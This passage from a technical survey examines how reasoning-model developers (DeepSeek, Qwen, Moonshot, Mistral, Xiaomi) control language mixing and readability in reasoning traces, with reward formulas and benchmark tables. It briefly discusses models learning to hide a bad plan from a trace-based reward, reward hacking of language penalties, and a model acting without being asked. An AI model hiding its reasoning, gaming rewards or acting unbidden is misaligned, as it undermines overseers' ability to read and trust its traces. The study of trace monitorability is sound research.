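| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 2,164 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 3,456 | 81.0 | 2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 10 | 1,318 | 82.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 581 | 34.9 | 25.4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 684 | 53.0 | 24.2 |

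The researchers conclude that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or R1, which were the most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models. Across all the models and tests, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39.

Length matters more, correlating with transfer utility at 0.68 overall and 0.83 on MATH. After the researchers adjusted for length, the new MATH ranking correlated with the original at only 0.41. R1 seems to help weaker models largely because its traces are long and leave out few steps. Neither remedy directly rewards length or completeness, and the three models connected with the remedies finished third, tenth and last.

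On MATH, traces that helped a weak model continue were generally also easier for it to check. Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of R1's wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was an exception. Its traces ranked tenth for transfer, but its errors were the easiest to catch among these five models.

The pattern reversed on GPQA, where Phi-3-Mini accepted nearly all of R1's wrong traces as correct. The researchers attribute this to a lack of scientific knowledge. A reader can check a sum from the trace alone, but needs to know some chemistry to verify a claim about a chemical reaction. Phi-3-Mini did barely better than chance at judging GPQA traces overall, so the differences between models are weak evidence. Still, a long, orderly trace with a factual error may persuade a reader who lacks the knowledge to spot it, and R1's conversational style could well add to the effect.

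The study did not test people, who may find a 3,456-token trace more tiring than helpful. It also ran R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking through the hosting company Fireworks, so its results for those models depend on Fireworks' set-up, just as Jose's depended on Targon's.

The researchers scored the traces with three existing reward models and found almost no relationship between the scores and transfer utility on the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved. Two of the three tended to give higher scores to traces that spread their useful information evenly, but that property was very closely associated with short traces, so the scores may simply have reflected brevity. Favoring high-scoring traces, as training against a reward model does, would not reliably make traces more useful to a weaker reader.

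### Whether odd wording is the default

According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a typical R1 trace on GPQA is long but fluent throughout. The note contrasts this with o3, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, whose traces start out odd but readable and soon fill with words such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". Both models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about why only o3 came to write this way.

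Some think that reinforcement learning produces odd wording by default, because words drift from their ordinary meanings when nothing in the reward preserves them. On this view, R1 is readable because DeepSeek intervened. Other companies with readable models may have intervened in similar ways without disclosing it.

Others think a model that starts out readable will usually stay readable. They point out that open models from many companies write something close to ordinary English, and that wording as strange as o3's appears mainly in OpenAI's models. If OpenAI trained its later models on o3's traces, those models could have picked up the wording from o3 and would not count as separate evidence.

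Some of what looks like a new shorthand may be an imitation of human notes. DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg" in its traces. The abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one, so a code developed to save tokens would not include it. People do abbreviate words this way, however.

R1 can't settle the argument, because both sides would expect its traces to be readable. They also broadly agree that developers could prevent much of the odd wording. They disagree about whether it would appear without any intervention, and the evidence on that is poor because companies rarely publish everything they did to a model's traces. If we assume every readable model had a hidden intervention, no model could count as evidence against the view that odd wording appears without one.

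R1-Zero comes closest to a model without intervention. DeepSeek reported that it had poor readability and mixed languages, but not that it used ordinary words with private meanings. That counts slightly against the first view, although DeepSeek may not have looked for such words.

Fine-tuning on example traces doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Fine-tuning during o3's safety training appears to have made the model repeat its odd words more often. The example traces evidently need to be readable, and it may matter when in training the model sees them. Running the same long reinforcement learning with and without readable examples would show whether the examples keep familiar words from changing meaning.

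Another objection to intervening through the reward is that any reward that depends on the trace trains how the trace looks. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to follow the plan without writing it down. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores for a related reason, which is that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A language count can be defended on the grounds that it scores only form. An English trace that describes cheating earns as much as an honest one, so the count gives the model no direct reason to hide the cheating. This defence would not apply to a reward from a judge that scores clarity or good sense.

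## Qwen and Kimi: how later recipes treated the tradeoff

A developer can discourage language mixing without changing the reward, by removing mixed-language traces from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for Qwen3 in May 2025. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, instead rewarded shorter traces in its first published reasoning recipe.

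### From QwQ-32B-Preview to QwQ-32B

*QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown* (2024), the Qwen Team's post introducing QwQ-32B-Preview, listed language mixing first among the model's limitations. It said the model might switch languages unexpectedly, making its responses less clear. The second limitation was circular reasoning, which could lead to long responses that never reached an answer.

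QwQ-32B followed in 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen trained it for reasoning directly with reinforcement learning rather than having it imitate a stronger model, and that Qwen reported scores comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. The Pennsylvania researchers found that QwQ-32B switched languages on far fewer Chinese problems than the preview did, but they could only guess why. Its habits matter because Qwen used it to write the first reasoning traces that Qwen3 imitated.

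### The traces Qwen3 imitated

Qwen3 is a family of eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters that can each answer with or without a reasoning trace. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages after pretraining: fine-tuning on cold-start data, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning that added the ability to answer without a trace, and reinforcement learning on general tasks.

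Qwen made the cold-start data as follows:

1. The developers collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of program tests.
2. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to find questions whose answers were hard to verify and questions that it could already answer correctly without a reasoning trace. They removed both kinds.
3. QwQ-32B wrote several responses to each remaining question. Where it consistently failed, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses.
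4. For questions with at least one correct response, the developers discarded every response that had a wrong final answer, substantial repetition, obvious guesswork, a summary that disagreed with the trace, "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts", or a suspicious resemblance to the questions held back for validation.
5. They fine-tuned the model on a selected subset of what was left.

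The filters for repetition and language mixing correspond to the first two faults Qwen listed for the preview model. The filters for guesswork and for disagreement between trace and summary also address the trace's content, whereas DeepSeek's readability filter for R1 looked only for faults of form. Removing guesswork should help someone checking a solution more than removing faults of form, provided the filter could recognise it. Qwen doesn't say how it detected guessing or how many responses each filter removed.

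Removing questions that a chat model could answer without a trace may also have helped. In the Stanford puzzle experiments, models often wrote empty traces on tasks they could learn just as well without reasoning. A trace is more useful on harder questions, but Qwen did not test whether removing the easier ones made its models' answers depend more on their traces.

The language filter could pass a trace written entirely in English even if the question was in Thai, because the trace contains no mixing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a later version that always reasons before answering, failed M-Thinker's language check on essentially every question before its extra training, apparently because it reasoned in English. So a model family whose training included traces filtered for mixing can still reason in a language the user didn't choose, though this result doesn't show that the filter caused the model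 to reason in English.

### A small set and 170 steps of reinforcement learning

Qwen kept the number of cold-start examples and training steps low. Its stated aim was to teach the model basic reasoning patterns without pushing for high scores immediately, leaving it more room to improve during reinforcement learning. Qwen's report doesn't give the size of the cold-start set or compare it with a larger one.

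DeepSeek took almost the opposite view when it blamed Dev1's weak mathematics on the limited size of its cold-start set. The two views are compatible because DeepSeek was explaining a score measured right after fine-tuning, while Qwen cared about the score after reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on fewer examples may score lower at first but higher in the end. To test this, Qwen would have had to apply the same reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned on cold-start sets of several sizes.

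For that second stage, the developers chose 3,995 questions that the model had not seen in the cold start and that were as hard as possible while still being learnable. They trained with GRPO, using large batches and many sampled outputs per question. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps, a gain of about four and a half problems out of 30.

Qwen describes no language-consistency reward for this stage. If there was none, nothing kept the traces in one language, and choosing difficult questions would have increased the risk of language mixing.

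Qwen's training was shorter than the thousands of steps DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which probably limited language drift, although steps with large batches and many outputs can each change the model more. Qwen also kept the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, steady or slowly rising, which probably encouraged drift. High entropy helps a model find new solutions, but it also leaves more probability on unusual continuations, including switches of language. In the Llama experiment, sampling less randomly during training preserved most of the Ukrainian.

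### What the last two stages cost

The third stage fine-tuned the model on examples with and without traces. For the examples with traces, Qwen had the model from the second stage answer the cold-start questions again and selected from its responses. DeepSeek removed mixed-language traces at the equivalent point in R1's training. Qwen doesn't mention repeating its language filter here, so the model could have learned to imitate any language mixing that reinforcement learning had brought back.

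The fourth stage rewarded performance on more than 20 kinds of task. It rewarded the model for following instructions about content, format and length, for correctly using the tags that separate the trace from the answer, and for matching human preferences about helpfulness and style. The report describes no reward for the language of the trace at this stage.

Qwen published scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. CounterFactQA is Qwen's own test of whether a model notices that a question has a false premise.

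| Benchmark, thinking mode | After reasoning RL (%) | After adding non-thinking mode (%) | After general RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench but gained 12 on following instructions. Qwen suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss for the sake of versatility rather than readable reasoning. Both stages changed too much else for the table to isolate the effect of language consistency on accuracy. The losses are also small, and the 235-billion-parameter model finished at 85.7% on AIME, slightly above its score at the end of the reasoning stage.

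None of the benchmarks in the report measures the language of a trace. The multilingual ones, which include AIME problems in 55 languages, score only the answer, so a model that reasoned in English about a Swahili problem could get full marks.

Qwen provides some evidence that the traces affect the answers. Its models accept a "thinking budget", which sets a maximum length for the trace. When a trace reaches that length, the software cuts it off and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Performance on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science rose steadily as the budget grew. This resembles the truncation test in the Stanford study, except that Qwen measured accuracy rather than whether the model kept its original answer. Longer traces evidently helped the model, but these results don't show whether a reader could follow them.

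### Smaller models that copy a teacher word by word

Qwen's smaller models skipped the four stages and first learned to imitate the larger models' finished outputs. In a second phase, called on-policy distillation, each small model wrote its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a larger teacher model given the same text.

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% after 1,800.

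Distillation could also keep a trace in one language more precisely than a reward does. GRPO reinforces or discourages an output as a whole, while distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each word. If the student is likely to switch to Chinese where the teacher would almost certainly continue in English, training makes that switch less likely, even in a trace that reaches the right answer. The student also learns the teacher's faults, so if the teacher tends to answer Thai questions with English reasoning, the student will too. The method should have these effects on language, but Qwen's comparison reports only accuracy and computing time.

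Qwen's later releases changed other parts of the recipe. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes separate "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 and a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. According to the larger model's card, a new algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, made reinforcement learning stable and efficient. This successor to GRPO weighs and clips each response as a whole instead of token by token, a change that does not by itself favour traces that stay in one language.

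### Kimi k1.5: a reward for shorter traces

Moonshot introduced Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1. Its training also began with a small warm-up set of long reasoning traces. Moonshot prompted a model to write the traces for text and image questions, and kept those it had verified as accurate.

The set was meant to teach four habits: planning steps before carrying them out, evaluating intermediate results, reflecting on an approach and revising it, and exploring alternative solutions. Light fine-tuning was enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

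These habits can make a trace easier to follow, because a plan lets the reader know what to expect and an explicit check shows where the model had doubts. But a model can learn the phrases without doing what they describe, as in the R1 trace where the model announced a check and then only listed its earlier steps. The four habits also don't keep a trace in one language, since a model can plan in English and check in Chinese.

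During reinforcement learning, k1.5's traces grew longer than the developers wanted, so they added a reward for length. For each response $i$ to a question, they calculated

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}(i) - \text{min\_len}}{\text{max\_len} - \text{min\_len}}$$

where len is the length of the response, and min_len and max_len are the shortest and longest lengths among the responses to that question. A correct response receives $\lambda_i$. A wrong one receives $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0. If all the responses have the same length, none receives anything. The developers then multiplied the result by a weight and added it to the reward for the answer.

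An invented group of four responses shows the effect:

| Response | Length in tokens | $\lambda$ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 10,000 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Under Moonshot's length reward, a wrong answer can't gain anything by being short. DeepSeek's language reward has no such rule. Moonshot also found that the length reward could slow learning early in training, so it introduced the reward later.

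Shortening a trace can help the reader when it removes repeated checks of the same sum, but it makes the trace harder to verify when it removes a step the reader can't easily fill in. In the Carnegie Mellon test, short traces generally helped weaker models less.

The length reward could favour language mixing, because an English word can take one token fewer than its Chinese equivalent, as "undefined" did in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces. The formula measures length relative to the group, so small savings can matter when responses are close in length, though one token is trivial in the example above, where they differ by up to 8,000. If every response is correct and the lengths range only from 5,000 to 5,040 tokens, the shortest still receives 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A trace that saved 40 tokens by using English terms would then score a full point higher, before weighting, than one written entirely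 in Chinese. This follows from the arithmetic, and no one has measured such an effect in k1.5.

Moonshot published accuracy scores for long and short reasoning, whereas Qwen published none for its language filter. With long traces, k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH500. A version that Moonshot trained to give short traces scored 60.8% and 94.6%, which is nearly 17 points lower on AIME, the harder benchmark, but less than 2 points lower on MATH500. The two models were trained differently, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the length reward.

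### Kimi K2 to K3

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning combined rewards that a program can verify with a "self-critique" reward, based on the model's own grading of responses against written criteria. Such criteria could in principle include clarity, which a word count can't assess, but they could also teach a model to write whatever its own grader scores highly. K2 answers without a long reasoning trace, so its recipe offers little evidence about how such criteria would affect one.

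Moonshot later released a reasoning version, K2 Thinking. Its traces ranked first in the Carnegie Mellon transfer test, partly because they stated the answer early.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extended the training to images, using fine-tuning without visual examples followed by joint reinforcement learning on text and images. It also introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a task among agents that work in parallel. A person overseeing such a system needs to follow several traces at once and work out how they fit together. A language rule applied to each trace separately would not help the person relate the traces to each other.

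Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes writes in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on Moonshot's technical report, that Moonshot first used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to produce nine expert models, then on-policy distillation to combine all nine into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that the experts cover three domains at three effort levels each.

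K3, like Qwen's small models, therefore took its final writing style largely from teachers. An expert for low effort presumably learned to write tersely, and an expert for high effort to write at length. The readability of K3's traces would then depend on how the nine teachers write and on how well the final model keeps their styles separate.

Moonshot's launch post for K3 (Kimi, 2026) doesn't mention the language or readability of the model's traces. It lists three limitations: sensitivity to missing thinking history, a tendency to act without being asked, and a less polished user experience than its leading competitors offer. Language mixing was the first limitation on Qwen's list in 2024. Its absence from Moonshot's list could mean that the problem is gone, that it is rare, or that the company didn't consider it worth mentioning.

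The first of those limitations bears on whether the traces matter. Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier traces kept in the conversation. If the surrounding software fails to pass them back, or if a user switches to K3 in a session that another model began, K3's output may become "highly unstable". K3 evidently depends on having these traces in its later work. It might need their content, such as a plan made ten steps before, or it might just be reacting to an unfamiliar format, as Qwen3-8B may have done in *Why2Speak* when its trace was missing. Replacing the old traces with accurate plain-English summaries would help distinguish these explanations. If K3 worked as well with the summaries, it would be using information that a person could also read.

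### Why a filter can hide a cost that a reward exposes

Qwen controlled language through its data, while Kimi k1.5 used its warm-up set to control reasoning habits and its reward to control length. Filtering out mixed-language traces can have drawbacks that never appear in a developer's results, so Qwen3's high scores don't rule them out.

One way is by changing which questions remain. Suppose a model solves a question with probability $c$, and a share $m$ of its correct traces mix languages. If the developers sample $N$ responses, the chance of getting at least one correct, single-language trace is

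$$1 - \big(1 - c\,(1 - m)\big)^N$$

The table uses invented values for three questions, with eight responses to each.

| Question | Correct responses (%) | Mixed among correct (%) | Chance of a usable trace without filter (%) | Chance with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Hard | 10 | 80 | 57.0 | 14.9 |

The filter removes almost none of the easy questions and about three-quarters of the hard ones that would otherwise have stayed. The remaining traces look clean and are all correct, but the model sees fewer examples of difficult reasoning. The real effect on Qwen3 was probably much smaller, because QwQ-32B mixed languages in under a third of the Chinese problems in the Pennsylvania test, and similar models hardly ever did so on English ones. Qwen also wanted a small set and saved difficult questions for reinforcement learning,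 and those questions could have made up for any that the filter removed.

Reinforcement learning also makes any accuracy lost to filtering hard to see. A filter acts once, before reinforcement learning starts, and the model may have regained the lost accuracy by the end. The effect of a language reward is easier to measure because it competes with the accuracy reward at every update, and a developer can plot both. The developer can also train a second copy of the model without the language reward and compare the two, which is how DeepSeek found its slight loss on programming.

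The model may also have gone back to mixing languages. DeepSeek's test is the best evidence for this, because its small model had learned from traces filtered for mixed languages and still became steadily less consistent when the reward covered only correct answers. High accuracy after filtering could therefore mean either that the model never needed to mix languages or that it learned to do so again because the reward didn't penalize it. A developer can't tell which without measuring the language of the final traces, and only in the first case has the filter made them readable without reducing accuracy.

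Qwen could settle this by training one copy of the model on filtered cold-start data and another on the same number of unfiltered traces for the same questions, then giving both identical reinforcement learning. The comparison would need to measure accuracy and count mixed-language traces at the end of training, because Qwen deliberately wasn't aiming for high scores right after fine-tuning. A third copy, with a language reward added, would show how keeping traces in one language affects accuracy during reinforcement learning, when the model is no longer imitating example traces.

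## Mistral, Xiaomi and later DeepSeek models: language terms in the reward

Qwen kept mixed-language traces out of the examples its models imitated. The French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium, its first large reasoning model, without example traces and instead put the language requirement in the reward. *Magistral*, Mistral's June 2025 technical report, therefore shows how a language reward performs on a large model without cold-start data.

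### Mistral's bonus of 0.1

Mistral wanted its models to reason in the user's language. In early experiments without a language rule, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in their outputs. *Magistral* (2025) describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users.

The developers translated 10% of their English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. After filtering, they had about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, so the translated share would be roughly 7,300, or 1,200 per language if they divided it evenly. They then added a bonus to the reward:

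1. Take the question, the trace and the answer, and remove formulas written in LaTeX and blocks of code from each.
2. Run fastText, a program that classifies text by language, on each of the three.
3. Add 0.1 to the reward if all three are in the same language.

A response in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading. The right format earns 0.1 and a correct answer another 0.9, while a response that comes close to the length limit loses up to 0.1. Leaving length aside, the possible totals for a well-formatted response are:

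| | Same language throughout | Languages differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A model loses little reward by switching to English. As with the M-Thinker researchers' version of this reward, training favours the switch once it raises accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points.

Mistral also changed GRPO in a way that limits the bonus's effect. It subtracts the group's mean reward as usual, but divides by the standard deviation across all the responses in an update instead of just those in the group. Suppose 16 responses to a French question are all correct and one reasons in English. Ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87. If the standard deviation across the update is 0.4, Mistral's version gives it about −0.23. Mistral compared three forms of normalisation and found no significant difference in accuracy or length, but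 did not report their effect on language.

The developers removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, because the model being trained moved far from it even with the penalty. This also removed one constraint on the style of the traces.

### Magistral's scores in seven languages

Magistral Medium's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6% during reinforcement learning, so a model trained with a language bonus can still improve greatly at mathematics. Mistral then translated the test into the six other training languages.

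| Language | AIME 2024 (%) | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6 | |
| Spanish | 69.3 | −4.3 |
| French | 68.5 | −5.1 |
| German | 66.8 | −6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 | −6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0 | −8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7 | −9.9 |

The differences are one to three problems out of 30. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible, but adds that the base model lost a roughly similar amount, which would mean that at least part of the gap existed before the bonus was introduced. Translation errors could also contribute. To isolate the effect of the constraint, Mistral would have needed to train a second model without the bonus and test it on the same translated questions.

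All six gaps are below the 11-point threshold, though Chinese comes close. The gaps compare different versions of a question, not different reasoning languages for the same one, so they are only a rough guide to how strongly the reward for correct answers pushed the model towards English. A bonus this small would probably not have kept Llama reasoning in Ukrainian, where the gap was far wider. The M-Thinker researchers' version failed completely on their smallest model.

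Mistral reports that Magistral Medium follows the user's language with minimal switching, and that it wrote all of its reasoning on the translated AIME problems in the language of the question. The developers also talked to the model in various languages and found that it could reason in languages outside the training set. They give no rate of language mixing for these results.

It is also unclear how much of the consistency came from the bonus. The training prompt told the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. Magistral Medium saw no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, but it started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. R1-Zero started from a base model, and its prompt did not specify a language. Mistral's published ablations, which vary one part of the training at a time, cover the type of problem,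 batch size and normalisation, but not the language bonus.

### Xiaomi's penalty and the problem of English in Chinese code

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi was less satisfied with its penalty for language mixing. *MiMo* (2025) reports that mixing appeared, as it had in R1-Zero, when the developers trained the 7-billion-parameter base model MiMo-7B-Base directly with reinforcement learning. They added the penalty to the reward but found it difficult to design.

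Chinese characters in an English trace are easy to detect because English prose, formulas and code rarely contain any. English words in a Chinese trace are much harder to judge because formulas and code also contain English words. A Chinese trace about a programming problem might mention a variable named "count", a function called "max" and a "for" loop. Flagging these words would penalise ordinary work, but ignoring every word that could be code would also miss "undefined", which QwQ-32B-Preview used in the middle of its Chinese sentences.

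Xiaomi concluded that the penalty did not fully solve language mixing and also created a risk of reward hacking, for example a model that always responds in English, even when the question is in another language. Suppose, for illustration, that a trace loses 0.2 in reward if the detector finds two languages in it. On Chinese programming questions, the detector flags 60% of the Chinese traces because of words like "count", but none of the English ones. Chinese traces then lose 0.12 on average. If both kinds are equally accurate, training favours English, and the model could switch to it entirely.

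Mistral's check closes this loophole by including the question, so an English trace for a Chinese question doesn't match. Xiaomi does not publish its formula, so it is unclear whether its penalty depended on the question's language.

Removing code and formulas first, as Mistral does, also prevents many false alarms. This only works when the model marks them as code or formulas, so a variable name in the middle of a sentence isn't removed. That rarely affects a classifier that labels the whole text, because a few English words won't change the label of a Chinese text. But for the same reason, such a classifier can miss real mixing, as langdetect did when it classified M-Thinker's mixed traces as Thai.

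The released model's training may not have included the penalty. Elsewhere in *MiMo*, Xiaomi states that it used only accuracy rewards, with none for format or length. Xiaomi most likely used the penalty in its experiments on the base model. The released model, MiMo-7B-RL, started from a version fine-tuned on about 500,000 examples, from which the developers had removed mixed-language samples. If this reading is right, Xiaomi's approach was similar to Qwen's, which controlled language through the data.

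### Language mixing in DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek was still dealing with mixed Chinese and English eight months after R1. In September 2025, after feedback from users, DeepSeek (2025) released V3.1-Terminus, an update to its V3.1 model, and promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups" and no more random characters. In the model card, DeepSeek claims only to have reduced both problems. It doesn't say how it did so, how common the mixing was, or whether users had seen it in the traces or in the answers.

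Most of the scores without tools barely changed. GPQA Diamond went from 80.1 to 80.7 and LiveCodeBench from 74.8 to 74.9, while the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell from 2091 to 2046. On BrowseComp, a test of web search, the score rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but on the Chinese version it fell from 49.2 to 45.0. Separating the two languages may have caused that drop, but DeepSeek also changed the search agent's template and tools in the same update, which could equally explain it.

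### The reward in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek still used the language-consistency reward in December 2025, but its stated scope had changed. For R1, DeepSeek had applied it to both reasoning and general requests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists it for reasoning and agent tasks, alongside a rule-based outcome reward and a length penalty. For general tasks, a language model acting as a generative reward model grades each response against criteria written for that prompt. Those criteria could include the language of the response, but DeepSeek doesn't say whether they do.

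Agent tasks make it harder to decide which foreign words are acceptable. DeepSeek's training data for web search covers several languages, so an agent answering an English question may need to quote a Chinese page. DeepSeek gives neither the formula nor the weight of the language reward for V3.2, but if it is still based on counting words, as it was for R1, an accurate quotation would slightly lower the agent's reward.

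DeepSeek also preserves language consistency by using top-p sampling during reinforcement learning, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Suppose the next token is one of two English words, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.36, or a Chinese word, with a probability of 0.04. With top-p at 0.95, the English words already cover 0.96 of the probability, so the model can't choose the Chinese one. GRPO therefore can't reinforce that word in a trace that happens to be correct.

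Top-p sampling introduces an error, though. With the Chinese word removed, the first English word's sampling probability rises to 0.60/0.96, or 0.625. The training software still calculates 0.60, because it uses the full vocabulary. GRPO uses the ratio between the two to measure how much the model has changed since it wrote the output, and here the ratio is 0.96 before the model has changed at all. DeepSeek corrects this with Keep Sampling Mask, which records the discarded tokens and excludes them from the training calculation as well.

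The company reports that the combination effectively preserves language consistency but gives no figures. This fits the Llama experiment, in which a lower top-p preserved most of the Ukrainian. MiMo's developers instead set top-p to 1.0, which excludes no tokens, to encourage varied outputs. The company's method should work best against stray foreign words. If a model is quite likely to start its reasoning about a Thai question in English, top-p sampling won't remove that opening.

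*DeepSeek-V3.2* does not test whether the language reward hurts performance. It does compare the standard model with V3.2-Speciale, a variant DeepSeek trained with a weaker length penalty. Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 with an average of 23,000 tokens, against 93.1% and 16,000 for the standard model. The length penalty may not explain the whole difference, because Speciale also trained only on reasoning data and used an extra method for mathematical proofs.

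### DeepSeek-V4: copying the language of ten teachers

V3.2's language reward was part of a stage that trained one model on reasoning, agent and general tasks together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced that whole stage with on-policy distillation, which Qwen used for its small models. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each through fine-tuning followed by GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then serve as teachers for a single student model.

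The specialists may still receive a language reward. DeepSeek adapted their training from V3.2's and refers to reward signals specific to each area. Its description of the training includes different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort, but no language term.

If the specialists do keep to one language, distillation should pass the habit on. At each step, training reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's:

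$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $\pi_E(v)$ is the teacher's. The divergence is not symmetrical. Suppose the student gives a Chinese word a probability of 5%, the teacher gives it 0.1%, and both give the remaining probability to the same English word. The divergence is then about 0.15. If the student gives the Chinese word 0.1% and the teacher gives it 5%, the divergence is about 0.05. Training therefore corrects a student that switches too readily about three times as strongly as one that switches too rarely.

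In V4's most thorough mode, DeepSeek uses the system prompt to instruct the model to write out every intermediate step, alternative considered and hypothesis rejected. Unlike a language reward, this instruction requires a complete trace, but DeepSeek presents it as a way to increase reasoning effort and doesn't report whether the traces became easier to check.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. In its announcement, DeepSeek credits part of the improvement to new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. According to the model card reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation stayed the same, "without algorithmic modifications", and the changes were in the training data. The card doesn't mention language mixing. V3.2 is therefore the latest of these models for which DeepSeek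 explicitly describes a language reward.

### Cold-start data becomes routine

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot, Mistral and Xiaomi had trained reasoning models on example traces before reinforcement learning. Mistral did so for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model released alongside Magistral Medium. Some of the examples were correct traces that Magistral Medium had generated during reinforcement learning, though Mistral excluded the short ones from early in training. Mistral added the larger model's responses to a wide range of other questions, along with 10% general instruction data.

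Mistral and Xiaomi also ran reinforcement learning without the examples, which allows a comparison that was not possible with DeepSeek's checkpoints. The table shows percentage scores.

| Model and benchmark | Examples only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small, AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Magistral Small, GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Magistral Small, LiveCodeBench | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
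| MiMo-7B, AIME 2024 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 68.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LiveCodeBench | 52.3 | 49.1 | 57.8 |

Starting from examples raised accuracy in four of the five rows and made almost no difference in the other. Magistral Small's examples came from a larger and stronger model, so these accuracy results show the value of learning from good solutions more than the value of learning from readable ones. Neither developer measured whether the extra stage made the final traces clearer.

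The fine-tuning sets had also grown far beyond the few thousand traces that DeepSeek edited for R1. Xiaomi went from about 500,000 examples to 6 million, which raised the fine-tuned model's AIME 2024 score from 58.7% to 68.3%. The earlier version had needed reinforcement learning to reach that score. Xiaomi had also tried light fine-tuning that mainly taught the expected answer format. That model started reinforcement learning ahead of the one trained directly from the base model, but fell behind it within about 500 steps. Qwen's preference for a small set doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because its examples taught reasoning patterns as well as format.

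In V3.2, DeepSeek used "cold start" in yet another sense, for a step meant to combine reasoning with tool use rather than to make reasoning readable. The company had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote prompts that asked the model to call tools within its reasoning. The results were unreliable, but the model occasionally did this, which gave reinforcement learning successful attempts to reinforce.

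### Definition, weight and reported cost

| Model | Language term | Size, against the reward for a correct answer | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Share of words in the target language | Up to 1, against 1 | Similar mathematics, slightly worse coding in a small test model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Language-consistency reward, no formula given | Not given | None given |
| Magistral | Yes-or-no check that question, trace and answer match | 0.1, against 0.9 | 4.3 to 9.9 points below English on translated AIME problems |
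| MiMo | Penalty for mixing, no formula given | Not given | No accuracy figure, but incomplete and open to gaming |

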